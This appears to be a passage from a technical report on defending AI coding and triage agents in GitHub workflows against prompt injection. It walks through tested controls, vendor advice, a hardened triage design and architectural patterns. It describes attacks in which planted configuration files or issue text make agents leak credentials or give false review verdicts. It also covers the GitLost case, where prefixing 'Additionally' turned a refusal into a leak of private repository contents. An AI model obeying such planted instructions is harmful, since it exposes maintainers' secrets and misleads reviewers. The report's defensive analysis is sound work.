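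| Control | Condition it acts on | Largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal token permissions | Useful capability | Permission to label issues also allows editing them |
| No secrets in jobs that outsiders can start | Useful capability | The agent still needs a key to its model |
| Checkout credential not saved on disk | Useful capability | Keys that other processes hold |
| Short tool list without a shell | Useful capability | False verdicts and model costs |
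| Author filter | The agent runs | Trusted people who start the agent on a stranger's text |
| No agent configuration files from untrusted branches | The text enters the context | Instructions elsewhere in the pull request |
| Outsiders' hidden text removed | The text enters the context | Instructions in plain view |
| Cap on input size | The text enters the context | Short requests for long answers |
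| Limits on outgoing traffic | Exit channel | GitHub itself |
| Prompt updates | Depends on the flaw | Flaws that nobody has reported |

### Credentials, tools and exits

A workflow file can list the permissions of its repository token, and GitHub then withholds any that are not listed. The list matters especially for Claude Code Action. When a project lets people without write access start this action, the action removes Anthropic keys, cloud credentials and GitHub's identity tokens from the environment of Claude's commands. It leaves the repository token there so that the project's own scripts can still call GitHub, according to Anthropic's release notes for version 1.0.77. An agent with a shell may therefore be able to use the token directly, but only with the permissions the token has been given.

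Deleting secrets from the workflow file doesn't keep all credentials out of a job, because some steps create their own. Wiz says the standard steps for logging in to Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud, Azure and Docker save credentials in files on the runner. It tested an issue triage workflow using an issue with a request for Gemini to provide an inventory for a changelog. Gemini refused to publish the inventory in a new issue but printed it in the job's log, along with the contents of a credential file. Wiz says models are much more likely to reveal the contents of files like these than ordinary GitHub secrets, and advises against using an agent with wide access in a workflow that creates such files.

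Detailed logs can leak the same files. When Wiz switched on Claude Code Action's full output, the log recorded the contents of a file that held credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the credentials as sensitive, but only after reading the file.

Limiting an agent to a few tools removes most ways of finding a credential, but each remaining tool needs scrutiny. Microsoft used Claude Code's file-reading tool to get a key that the shell could no longer access, and Google's triage agent leaked keys through a command for editing issues.

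Limits on outgoing traffic block some of the routes an attacker could use to send data out. In an example for a Claude workflow, StepSecurity sets its monitoring tool to audit mode, which records the runner's connections. A project can use this record to see which servers the job needs, then block the rest. It can't block GitHub, so data can still leave through public comments and pull requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not automatically approve commands that fetch web content, and in manual mode it asks the user. Approval requests don't help when the agent runs unattended on a runner, because nobody is there to answer them, so the project has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

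### Nine attacks against each control

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these controls against nine of their eleven attacks, all of which arrive in a pull request. Four steal credentials, four make the reviewer give a false verdict, and one runs up the project's bill. Six of the nine use a configuration file. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing that the documentation no longer matches the code. They ran every attack and task five times under each configuration.

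| Controls in place | Attacks that succeed (of 9) | Tasks done (of 5) | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All nine |
| Checkout credential not saved | 6 | 5 | Four false verdicts, theft of the Google key, the bill |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 | Four false verdicts, the bill |
| Markdown files removed | 3 | 4 | One theft and one false verdict through the pull request body, the bill |
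| Author filter | 0 | 4 | None in this suite |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | All nine |
| Credential not saved, restricted tools and Markdown removed | 2 | 4 | One false verdict through the pull request body, the bill |
| Those three and the author filter | 0 | 3 | None in this suite |

Not saving the checkout credential stops three of the four thefts and has no drawback. The fourth theft takes Google's key from the Gemini CLI process, where this setting has no effect. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting for every repository, with or without an AI agent. They list Google's workflow as already using it, but also report that an agent obeying a planted GEMINI.md file recovered a repository token from the runner's temporary files. Maintainers should therefore still check what remains on the disk.

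All four thefts use shell commands, so restricting the agent's tools stops them. No permission setting prevents a false verdict, because that attack succeeds once the reviewer leaves a flaw out of its comments, which requires no tool. Blocking the agent from merging changes doesn't correct the review either, and the agent can still leak a credential in a comment. Blocking merges helps only if a person then checks the code without relying on the agent's opinion.

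Restricting the tools and removing Markdown files each broke one legitimate task, presumably the same one, since the two together also broke only one. With the credential setting added, two attacks remain. One is an instruction in the pull request's body to give a false verdict. In the main experiment, it worked only on GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models, so a project could probably stop it by choosing a stronger model.

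The author filter scores zero because all nine attacks come from people outside the trusted list, so the agent never runs. That doesn't show that the agent is safe when it does run. A malicious configuration file that someone has already merged would still take effect, and a stranger's text might too when a trusted person starts the agent. Nine attacks are also too few to estimate what share of real attacks each control would stop.

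### Configuration files beyond Markdown

Removing every Markdown file is a crude way to keep an agent from treating an outsider's instructions as the owner's. It also removes documentation that the reviewer may need, and it misses other formats. Gemini CLI can load custom commands that contain prompts from TOML files, a common format for settings. Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test attacks through either, but they warn that vendors keep adding such mechanisms, so any fixed list of files will go out of date.

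If the workflow skips the review for pull requests that change only a configuration file, an attacker can still trigger the review by adding a small code change. Blocking every pull request that changes CLAUDE.md would stop the tested Claude attacks, but it would also block legitimate updates to the file.

A more precise method is to load all agent configuration from the project's base branch and treat the outsider's versions only as material to review. Claude Code Action now restores project configuration from the base branch when it runs on a pull request. The drawback is small, since legitimate changes to the instructions are only delayed until someone merges them. A project that uses another harness, or runs Claude Code without the action, has to set this up itself.

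### Capping the cost

The body of a pull request can contain up to 65,536 characters. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that this is about 22,100 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, and that one attack costs $1.11 if Claude writes the longest answer allowed and $0.32 if it refuses. A hundred such pull requests would cost the project $32 to $111 and the attacker nothing. A workflow can't lower GitHub's limit, but it can check the length in a step before the agent starts.

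An input cap would save at most about 30 cents of the $1.11, because a 32,000-token answer accounts for $0.80 at the researchers' price of $25 per million output tokens. A short request for a very long answer would still get through. Limits on the length of the answer and the number of steps would therefore be more effective. An input cap also blocks honest contributors who submit long descriptions.

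### The cost to newcomers

An author filter protects the project by keeping the agent from running automatically on text from outsiders, who submit much of the material these agents are supposed to handle. A newcomer's pull request gets no agent review by default and may wait longer for a human one. A maintainer can start the agent by hand, but the agent then reads the same text and can still follow malicious instructions in it.

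For review agents, a reasonable compromise would be to admit past contributors, whom Wiz's recommended filter excludes. GitHub attributed none of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census to a past contributor to the target project, although it no longer had this information for eight. A filter that also admitted past contributors would still have blocked all 29 attacks from accounts with no association with the project. An attacker could get around this filter by first getting a harmless typo fix merged, but that takes time and a maintainer's cooperation.

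The compromise is much less useful for triage, because many people who report bugs have never contributed code. A project that wants automatic triage has to let strangers start the agent and rely on the other controls.

### Removing hidden text by author

In the replays by Nakibly and Babo, no model obeyed an attack once the researchers removed HTML comments. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also filters out HTML comments. In research published in April 2026, Guan got instructions to Copilot through an HTML comment, so GitHub either added the filter later or left a gap in it.

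Filtering out hidden text could disrupt projects that use it for tasks such as instructing AI reviewers and coordinating several agents. For example, if a filter deleted the markers agents use to claim issues, two agents could start working on the same issue.

Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, which would remove hidden text that outsiders wrote and keep what the project's members and bots wrote. This answers the objection well, but two details can make the filter fail.

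An outsider's issue may include hidden guidance from the project's own form. A filter that checks only the poster's account would delete that guidance, so the filter should also compare hidden text with the project's templates and keep exact matches.

Second, the filter needs a list of trusted accounts, because GitHub's author association field misclassifies some insiders. For 299 of the 1,519 coordination markers, about a fifth, it listed the writer only as a contributor, although Nakibly and Babo verified that the writer led the project.

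The filter also has to process everything the agent reads. Wiz found that Claude Code Action has a function that removes HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions and several other kinds of hidden text. But the agent may still receive the raw text if it uses a command to fetch the issue.

### What the vendors advise

The table compares the four main actions. The defaults come from Wiz's undated study, so some may have changed.

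| Action | Who can start the agent by default | What the agent can do by default | Advice or example from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | People with write access | Write files, use Git and push changes | If outsiders can start it, restrict tools and token permissions |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | People with write access | Write in its workspace and use a sandboxed shell | Limit who can start it, clean the input and remove administrator rights |
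| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Anyone the workflow admits | Write files, use a limited shell, push changes and open pull requests | Warns about `pull_request_target`; example allows five shell commands |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | Anyone the workflow admits | None of these, but a connector can add pull requests | GitHub's Agentic Workflows separate untrusted text from the environment that acts |

The most detailed checklist is in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, which tells projects to check outside text for hidden instructions, replace keys at once if they may have leaked, and run Codex as the last step of its job so that later steps don't inherit anything Codex changed. The action keeps the OpenAI key in a separate proxy program that passes Codex's requests to OpenAI. A process with administrator rights could read the key from the proxy's memory, so the action gives up those rights before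 it starts Codex.

The action's read-only mode prevents Codex from changing files or using the network, but it leaves the administrator rights in place, and OpenAI warns projects not to rely on it alone. On Windows runners, the action supports only its "unsafe" mode, which removes no privileges.

Vendors' own examples don't always follow the strictest advice. According to Isbarov and colleagues, the Anthropic and OpenAI examples they tested saved the checkout credential, while Google's did not. OpenAI's current example gives the Codex job permission to write to pull requests, even though a separate job posts the review. An older example in the GitHub version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* gives the Codex job only read access to the code, which is safer. Many projects copied Anthropic's triage example, so an omission in a vendor's example can spread widely.

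Maintainers also need to install updates. Underhill (2026), in *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, advised organisations in June to review their automated workflows after Anthropic had repaired the action's permission check. Another flaw followed in August, described in CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The action is meant to exclude text added after a maintainer starts a run, but someone with GitHub's triage role and no write access could move the cut-off time forward and insert new text. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or "high". A stranger could not use it, because a project has to grant the triage role. However, a project that stopped updating in June would still have the flaw.

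Projects that pin an action to an exact version can still get fixes if a tool proposes each new version for a maintainer to approve.

### Hardening an issue triage workflow

The defence experiment left out attacks that arrive through issues because the controls it tested apply to pull requests, so a triage workflow needs its own analysis. Isbarov and colleagues tested an example workflow published by Anthropic. It starts when someone opens an issue, lets anyone start the agent, saves the checkout credential and sets no limit on the agent's tools. Suppose a project wants to keep this workflow but use it only for labelling.

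The first lines, which the project leaves unchanged, name the event and the people who may start the agent. The remaining lines have to be safe even if an attacker starts the job and the model follows the attacker's instructions. Wiz recommends assuming the same of any agent whose input an attacker can control.

The project gives the token permission only to write to issues, so the agent can no longer open a pull request with a suggested fix. It can still edit other people's issues if its tools allow it. The workflow passes this token to the action explicitly so that the action doesn't use one with wider permissions. As a result, the labels appear under the name of GitHub's general automation account.

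The only remaining secret is the key to the model provider. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and watching for calls from new addresses or sudden increases in use. With separate keys, the project can cancel a stolen triage key without stopping its other agents. The maintainers have one more key to manage, and they cannot use a cloud login that writes credentials to the disk.

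The project then deletes the step that downloads the repository, because the agent can choose most labels from the report alone. This leaves no checkout credential or code for the agent to read. But the agent can't check whether a reported function exists. It also no longer sees the project's CLAUDE.md file, so the maintainers have to put their labelling rules in the prompt. If the agent needs the code, the project should keep the step and set it not to save the credential.

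The project's biggest change is to replace the unrestricted set of tools with one script that accepts labels from a fixed list and applies them only to the issue that started the run. The project also denies general shell access, file reading and web access by name. The agent can no longer search for duplicates, reply to the reporter or try to reproduce the bug, which is probably the largest loss in the process. The script depends on Claude Code's permission system, for which RyotaK has reported about 50 bypasses. Applying the labels in a separate job would remove that dependence.

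An added step removes hidden text that does not match the project's form and cuts the rest of the issue's text to 8,000 characters before the agent receives it. That is about 2,700 tokens at the rate Isbarov and colleagues measured. A long error log may lose the lines that explain the failure, so the step should keep the end of the text as well as the beginning.

The project's prompt labels the issue's text as untrusted and limits the agent to one task, as Microsoft advises. This adds only a few tokens, but it makes the agent less likely to obey instructions in that text without ruling it out.

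The project also limits the number of steps and the running time, so some complicated reports will go unlabeled. It turns off the detailed log, which will give maintainers less information when a run fails. A network rule allows connections only to GitHub and the model provider. Because the agent has no web tool, the rule's main drawback is the work of keeping the list of addresses current.

Finally, the project makes sure that no label the agent can apply starts another workflow or counts as an approval. Nakibly and Babo warn that an agent's verdict alone should never open a security gate. A maintainer now has to add the label that sends an issue to an automatic fixer, which slows that step.

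After these changes, a stranger who gets the model to follow their instructions can mislabel an issue and spend a little of the project's money. To steal the provider's key, they would also need to exploit a flaw in the harness.

Datadog, a monitoring company, seems to have benefited from a similar approach. During the hackerbot-claw attacks, the bot tried to inject instructions into Datadog's triage workflow, and Claude refused to follow them. According to sysdesign-wiki, a secondary summary of Datadog's account, no secrets would have been at risk even if Claude had obeyed.

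### Testing on a live runner

Maintainers can test the hardened workflow in a disposable copy of the repository, using credentials that give access to nothing valuable. They should submit the attacks from an account with no rights in the copy, because results from the wrong account can be misleading, as with the build-log attack that worked only for the repository's owner. They should also submit a sample of old, genuine issues to check whether the agent still labels them correctly.

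Isbarov and colleagues have released GitInject with all eleven attacks, so a project doesn't have to build such a test from scratch. To add a workflow, the user supplies its file and a short description file. The attacks that arrive through issues are the ones relevant to triage, and maintainers should add some written for their own labels and tools.

Simulations are faster and cheaper than live runs, but the three simulated benchmarks mentioned earlier missed most or all of the attacks that worked on live runners. The researchers wrote ten tasks for this comparison. Six depended on files or processes that exist only on a real runner, two involved actions that a real sandbox or network limit blocks, and two were control tasks that a simulation can represent accurately. Combining the tasks with five models and two kinds of job gave 100 cases, of which 69 could be compared across all three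 benchmarks and live runs.

| Benchmark | Real attacks missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71%) | 8 (15%) | 74% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 80% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 80% |

As the last column shows, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Because 55 of the 69 attacks failed on live runners, a program that called every attack harmless would also have scored 80 per cent. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for AgentDojo's miss rate is wide, from 45 to 88 per cent. The lower end of the interval for the other two benchmarks is about 79 per cent.

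In many of the attacks that the benchmark recorded as failures, the model ran the planted command, but the simulated shell had no saved credential to return. A maintainer who tested a new control this way could credit it with stopping an attack that the simulation could never have carried out. A simulator that included the runner's files and processes would probably give more accurate results.

A few live runs without a successful attack are not enough to show that the success rate is low. By the Wilson formula used earlier, a project needs 73 such runs before the upper end of the 95 per cent interval falls below 5 per cent. At one to two minutes per run, that takes about an hour and a quarter to two and a half hours if they run one after another. The result applies only to the text, model and versions tested. An update to the harness can add a new configuration file or change a tool's access,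 so maintainers should repeat the test before accepting an update.

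## Keeping the agent that reads apart from the job that acts

The hardened triage workflow still puts the model, its labelling tool and a repository token in one job, so it depends on Claude Code's permission system to keep the agent from doing anything except labelling. A project can remove that dependence by splitting the work into two jobs. In the first job, a model reads the issue but cannot act on the project. Ordinary code in the second job then acts on the project, without ever treating the issue's text as instructions. These designs assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they limit what the attacker gains when it does.

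### A model that can only choose a label

Suppose a project wants every new issue to get one of five labels: bug, feature, question, documentation or unsure.

1. A new issue starts the first job, whose repository token can only read.
2. A short program sends the issue's title and body to a model and asks for one of the five labels. The program holds the key to the model provider, but the model has no tools with which to look for it.
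3. The first job passes the model's answer to a second job, which has permission to write to issues.
4. Code in the second job compares the answer with the list, replaces anything other than an exact match with "unsure", and applies the label.

The code takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so an attacker who controls the model's answer can't put the label on someone else's issue. OpenAI moved toward this design when it replaced its Codex labelling agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands.

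The fixed list also limits how much information can leave the run. A choice among five labels carries about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). If the model's input contained a 160-bit secret, an attacker would need at least 69 issues to read it from the labels. That is slow but possible, so the project should still keep secrets out of the input.

The attacker can still get the agent to choose a wrong label from the list. The code can't detect this because it only checks that the label is on the list. If the label only helps maintainers sort their work, someone loses a minute correcting it. The harm is much greater if another job treats the label as an approval and starts a code-writing agent, because the attacker has then chosen that agent's next task. A person should apply any label that can start an agent, as in the hardened workflow.

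Like the hardened workflow, this design gives up most of what makes a triage agent useful, but a project can restore some functions without giving the model tools. For example, a program could find ten similar issues and ask the model which one, if any, the new issue duplicates. A planted instruction could make the model match a genuine bug report to an unrelated issue, so the program should suggest the match to a maintainer and leave the issue open.

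### GitHub's general version

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same separation to a wider range of jobs. Maintainers describe a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. The threat model in GitHub's *Security Architecture* includes an attacker who has taken over the agent's container and can do anything the container's privileges allow. It excludes covert channels, which carry data out through a system's normal behaviour, as the Hugging Face download counts did in the attack on Claude Code.

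A run has four main stages:

1. **Cleaning the input.** The workflow checks who caused the event and cleans the title, body or comment that came with it. It neutralises HTML tags, removes control characters and replaces links to unlisted sites with the word "redacted".
2. **Running the agent.** The agent works in a container with read-only permissions. A firewall lets it contact only listed sites.
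3. **Checking the output.** The agent can't post or change anything itself. It saves its proposed comments, labels and code changes in a file, and a second AI agent inspects them for leaked credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy.
4. **Applying the output.** If the proposals pass, separate jobs carry them out. Each job has only the permissions for its own kind of action, such as adding a comment or opening a pull request.

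Cleaning the input does little against an instruction in plain English, because it changes the text's form but not its meaning. The half-megabyte size limit is also high, since GitHub's own limit on pull request descriptions is lower.

The separation at the second stage is stronger because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent "cannot directly modify repository state". An attacker can still modify it indirectly by getting the agent to propose something that a later job is allowed to do. The inspecting agent may catch this, but it may also make the same mistake as the first agent, because by default it uses the same AI engine and reads output that the attacker has influenced.

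For agents that need more of the runner, GitHub provides a permissive mode that weakens the container by giving them read and write access to the runner's home and temporary folders, where earlier steps may have left credentials. For supported agents, a proxy can make the model calls so that the agent doesn't need the provider's key. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate code already running in the agent's container. Such code could presumably still make model calls at the project's expense, even without seeing the key.

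#### Filtering by author

The system can also hide text from the agent according to who wrote it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a scale of trust with merged code at the top, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, then newcomers with no history in the project. A maintainer sets the lowest level that the agent may see. Content from blocked users never reaches the agent.

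For triage, GitHub Next suggests admitting contributors but excluding newcomers with no history. Fewer people can then attack the agent, but like an author filter, this also leaves many first bug reports unsorted.

A maintainer can add a chosen label to an issue so that the filter treats it like a collaborator's content. GitHub Next describes the label as one a maintainer adds, but one of its examples is "triaged", which a triage agent might also apply. If the filter doesn't check who added the label, a stranger could trick the triage agent into applying it, and a more powerful agent would then accept the stranger's issue as approved text. A project should therefore choose a label that none of its agents can set.

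#### Release and remaining exceptions

GitHub released Agentic Workflows as a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview in June, then made it generally available on 28 October. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that it works on GitHub's free and paid plans. Workflow authors can require a person to review the agent's proposals before any write job runs. The agent can also run in a small virtual machine, which isolates it more strongly than a container.

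A default cap of $10 per run limits the cost of a single attack, but a stranger who files a hundred issues could still cost the project up to $1,000 if each one starts a run.

These protections apply only to workflows that keep to the standard structure. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. GitHub also says that custom steps and integrations need separate review. The compiler's strict mode blocks write permissions for the agent's job, but maintainers have to secure any jobs they add.

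### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that didn't require the agent to have write access. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could propose a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. In it, they asked for the contents of a README file in a private repository. An automated process assigned the issue, and the assignment started the agent. The agent fetched README files from both the public and the private repository, and the workflow posted their contents in a public comment.

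GitHub's safeguards had stopped earlier versions of the request. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the original instruction but followed it when the researchers added "Additionally" to the front. The model then apparently treated the instruction as part of the task it was already doing.

Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so no other organisation's data leaked. Levi says an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but in the demonstrated workflow a person or an automated process also had to assign the issue, which an outsider can't do. Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers too. A real attacker would also need to know or guess the name of a private repository, or get the agent to list the ones it could read.

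#### Why separating the writes did not help

All of the design's restrictions on writing could have worked correctly without preventing this leak. Read-only access was enough for the attack, because the attacker wanted the agent to read something. The firewall would not have blocked the data, because it left through GitHub. The job that posted the comment had permission to post comments. The inspecting agent looks mainly for credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy, and an ordinary README may contain none of these.

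The leak required only access to private data and somewhere public to post it. Invariant Labs had shown the same combination a year earlier with a developer's assistant, but GitLost didn't require a developer to be present.

A rule restricting where information may go could have prevented the leak. GitHub Next describes such a rule as part of decentralised information flow control, a security model in which every piece of data and every program carries labels. Secrecy labels record where private data came from, and integrity labels record how much the system trusts the data.

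Let A be the agent's set of secrecy labels and R the set belonging to whatever it tries to read or write. The agent may read only if R is contained in A, and it may write only if A is contained in R. In GitLost, an agent allowed to read the private repository would carry that repository's label. A public issue has no secrecy labels, so A is not contained in R and the system would block the comment.

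GitHub had built the labels but was not enforcing this rule. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system tracked the flow of private data without controlling it, and that filtering by author "cannot prevent leaks across repos". According to Rojas, the general release added enclaves meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. It is unclear whether the enclaves enforce the same rule or would have stopped GitLost.

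Strict enforcement would block some harmless actions. The agent has to carry the private repository's label before it reads anything there, so it couldn't comment on a public issue even if the comment contained nothing private. A project that wants an agent to use private documentation to answer public questions would need a trusted way to clear the answers for release. Most projects don't need this and can avoid the problem by restricting the agent to one repository.

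#### Configuration or design

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish but did not respond to The Register. Noma had proposed a note in GitHub's documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it.

Expert Insights puts much of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. The argument is strong because GitHub's standard repository token works only for its own repository, so somebody must have given the workflow a broader credential. Without that credential, the agent could not have read the private file.

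Others describe a flaw in the product, as SecurityWeek does in the title of *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Levi attributes the attack to the lack of a strict boundary between the system's instructions and untrusted text. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra argues that private repositories were only ever an organisational boundary, which held as long as every reader was an employee.

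The maintainer's configuration caused this leak, but the design allowed that configuration and did not prevent the predictable result. A compiler that can reject write permissions could also reject a workflow that reads strangers' text, has access to private repositories and comments in public. The Next Web reports Noma's view that the flaw cannot be fixed in code. Code probably cannot stop the model from following the request, but it can still block the publication of what the model has read.

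### Designs that restrict the whole agent

Researchers had proposed more general designs before GitHub released its system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action. The last column of the table is a judgement about coding agents based on how each pattern works.

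| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | Cause a wrong choice if a stranger wrote the request | Triage |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content that those calls handle | Review |
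| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the system then combines with the others | Distort the answer about its own document | Triage and duplicate searches |
| Dual model | One model reads outside text without tools, while another uses tools and sees only placeholders for the first one's answers | Distort the content behind a placeholder | Review |
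| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before any outside text arrives | Distort the values that the program processes | Review and routine maintenance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed | Influence the steps taken before its removal | Fixed replies to issues |

The labelling job resembles the reading step of map-reduce, applied to one issue. The pattern keeps the issue from triggering any other action, but it reduces a whole bug report to one short answer.

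Planning first allows more varied work. A review agent could commit to fetching the diff, analysing it and posting one review. A planted instruction to search the runner for keys would then fail, because the plan contains no such step. An instruction to overlook a vulnerability could still succeed, because it would change only the content of the review.

None of the patterns suits open-ended coding well. When an agent fixes a bug, an error message may determine which file it opens next, and that file's contents may determine which test it runs. An agent that planned every step in advance couldn't respond to what it found. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility and think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees.

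#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) extend the dual-model and code-first ideas in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

Suppose a maintainer asks for a summary of an outsider's pull request, to be posted as a comment. The first model receives only the maintainer's request and writes a short program to fetch the pull request, get its text summarised and post the result. A special interpreter runs the program and, for the summary step, passes the outsider's text to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter attaches a record to the summary showing that it came from an outsider's pull request and who is allowed to read it. Before posting the comment, the interpreter checks this record against the project's security policy.

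The outsider's text can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before either model read the text. The design also blocks the GitLost attack. An ordinary request to answer an issue would not produce a program that reads another repository. Even if the maintainer had asked for such a search, the private file would carry a record of its permitted readers, and a suitable policy would stop the program from posting the file publicly.

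These guarantees hold only if the interpreter and the policy are correct, and they do not ensure that the summary is true. A planted sentence could still make the second model describe a dangerous change as harmless. Somebody must also write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the system will keep refusing useful work or asking a person for permission.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. AgentDojo's tasks involve things like email, banking and travel, where a program written in advance can often do the whole job, so the gap would probably be larger for an agent that has to explore unfamiliar code.

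CaMeL would suit a review agent whose steps are known in advance. It could also handle triage, but the simple labeller is easier to build and check. In open-ended coding, it could prevent an outsider's text from reaching a credential or a public comment through a forbidden route, but it couldn't verify that code written in response to a stranger's bug report was safe to merge.

There is little direct evidence of how well any of these designs protects a coding agent in practice. Isbarov and colleagues compared only settings and filters in live workflows, so their results can't be used to rank CaMeL against the simpler patterns.

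#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test for when an agent needs supervision. It uses the same three properties as Microsoft's advice on workflows: untrusted input, sensitive access, and the power to change state or communicate externally. An agent may have any two of them in a session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not act on its own, and that a person or another reliable check should validate what it does.

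The rule is easy to apply because a maintainer can check it by reading the workflow file. It would have flagged the GitLost workflow, which had all three properties. But it offers no guarantee comparable to CaMeL's, because an agent with only two of the properties can still post a false review or set a wrong label.

A triage agent, or a review agent for a public project, can usually meet the rule by giving up access to secrets and private data. An agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers often needs all three, because it reads their text, runs where credentials are available and changes code. The project then has to divide the work between sessions or have a person approve the agent's actions. Dividing the work helps only if the first session's output doesn't carry the stranger's instructions into the second.

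### Approving individual actions

A person can still stop an attack after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, if the approval request shows the exact action, including the full text of a comment or every changed line of code. The approver also needs to know where the information came from and who will be able to read it afterwards.

In GitLost, a maintainer who saw only the proposed comment might have taken the README text for public documentation. A notice that the text came from a private repository and would appear on a public issue would have made the problem obvious. Ordinary code should produce this notice from the system's own records, because an agent that has obeyed an attacker may also misdescribe what it is doing.

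A person approving the input can miss an attack because the model may receive text that the person can't see. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, the person who assigned the issue saw the harmless request but not the hidden instructions. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts of this kind in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. An approval screen should therefore show the raw text, with hidden parts and invisible characters marked.

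The same problem affects a feature of Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub Next, a maintainer can endorse an issue or comment with a thumbs-up, which raises it to the level of approved content. A maintainer who does this on the normal page may endorse a paragraph that the page doesn't display. The endorsement should lapse if anyone edits the text.

An approver who sees only the exact command may have no obvious reason to refuse it. In the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht built around a setup tool, for example, the agent ran an ordinary initialisation command, which fetched the harmful part from the attacker's server. In such a case, a sandbox without credentials would protect the developer better than approval would.

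An approval rule also has to cover every way of reaching the same result. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that GitHub required approval for workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but not when other people triggered workflows that Copilot had created. An attacker could therefore have Copilot write a workflow and then start it without going through Copilot.

Frequent approval requests create a different problem, because the approver gets used to saying yes. On the Gemini CLI repository, roughly one in 2,400 new issues and pull requests contained a known attack during the busiest period in the census. If an agent asked for one approval per item, a maintainer would on average approve about 2,400 harmless requests for each malicious one. At 30 seconds each, that would take 20 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. An agent that asks before every tool call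 makes this much worse, which is why many users allow a tool permanently.

Projects can reduce the number of approval requests by letting code decide the routine cases. A label from a harmless fixed list needs no approval, and a comment that would reveal private data to the public can be refused automatically. Because Agentic Workflows stores an agent's proposals, a maintainer can also judge all the proposals from a run at once instead of approving each step separately. That leaves more time for proposed code changes, which the approver has to read instead of relying on the agent's description.
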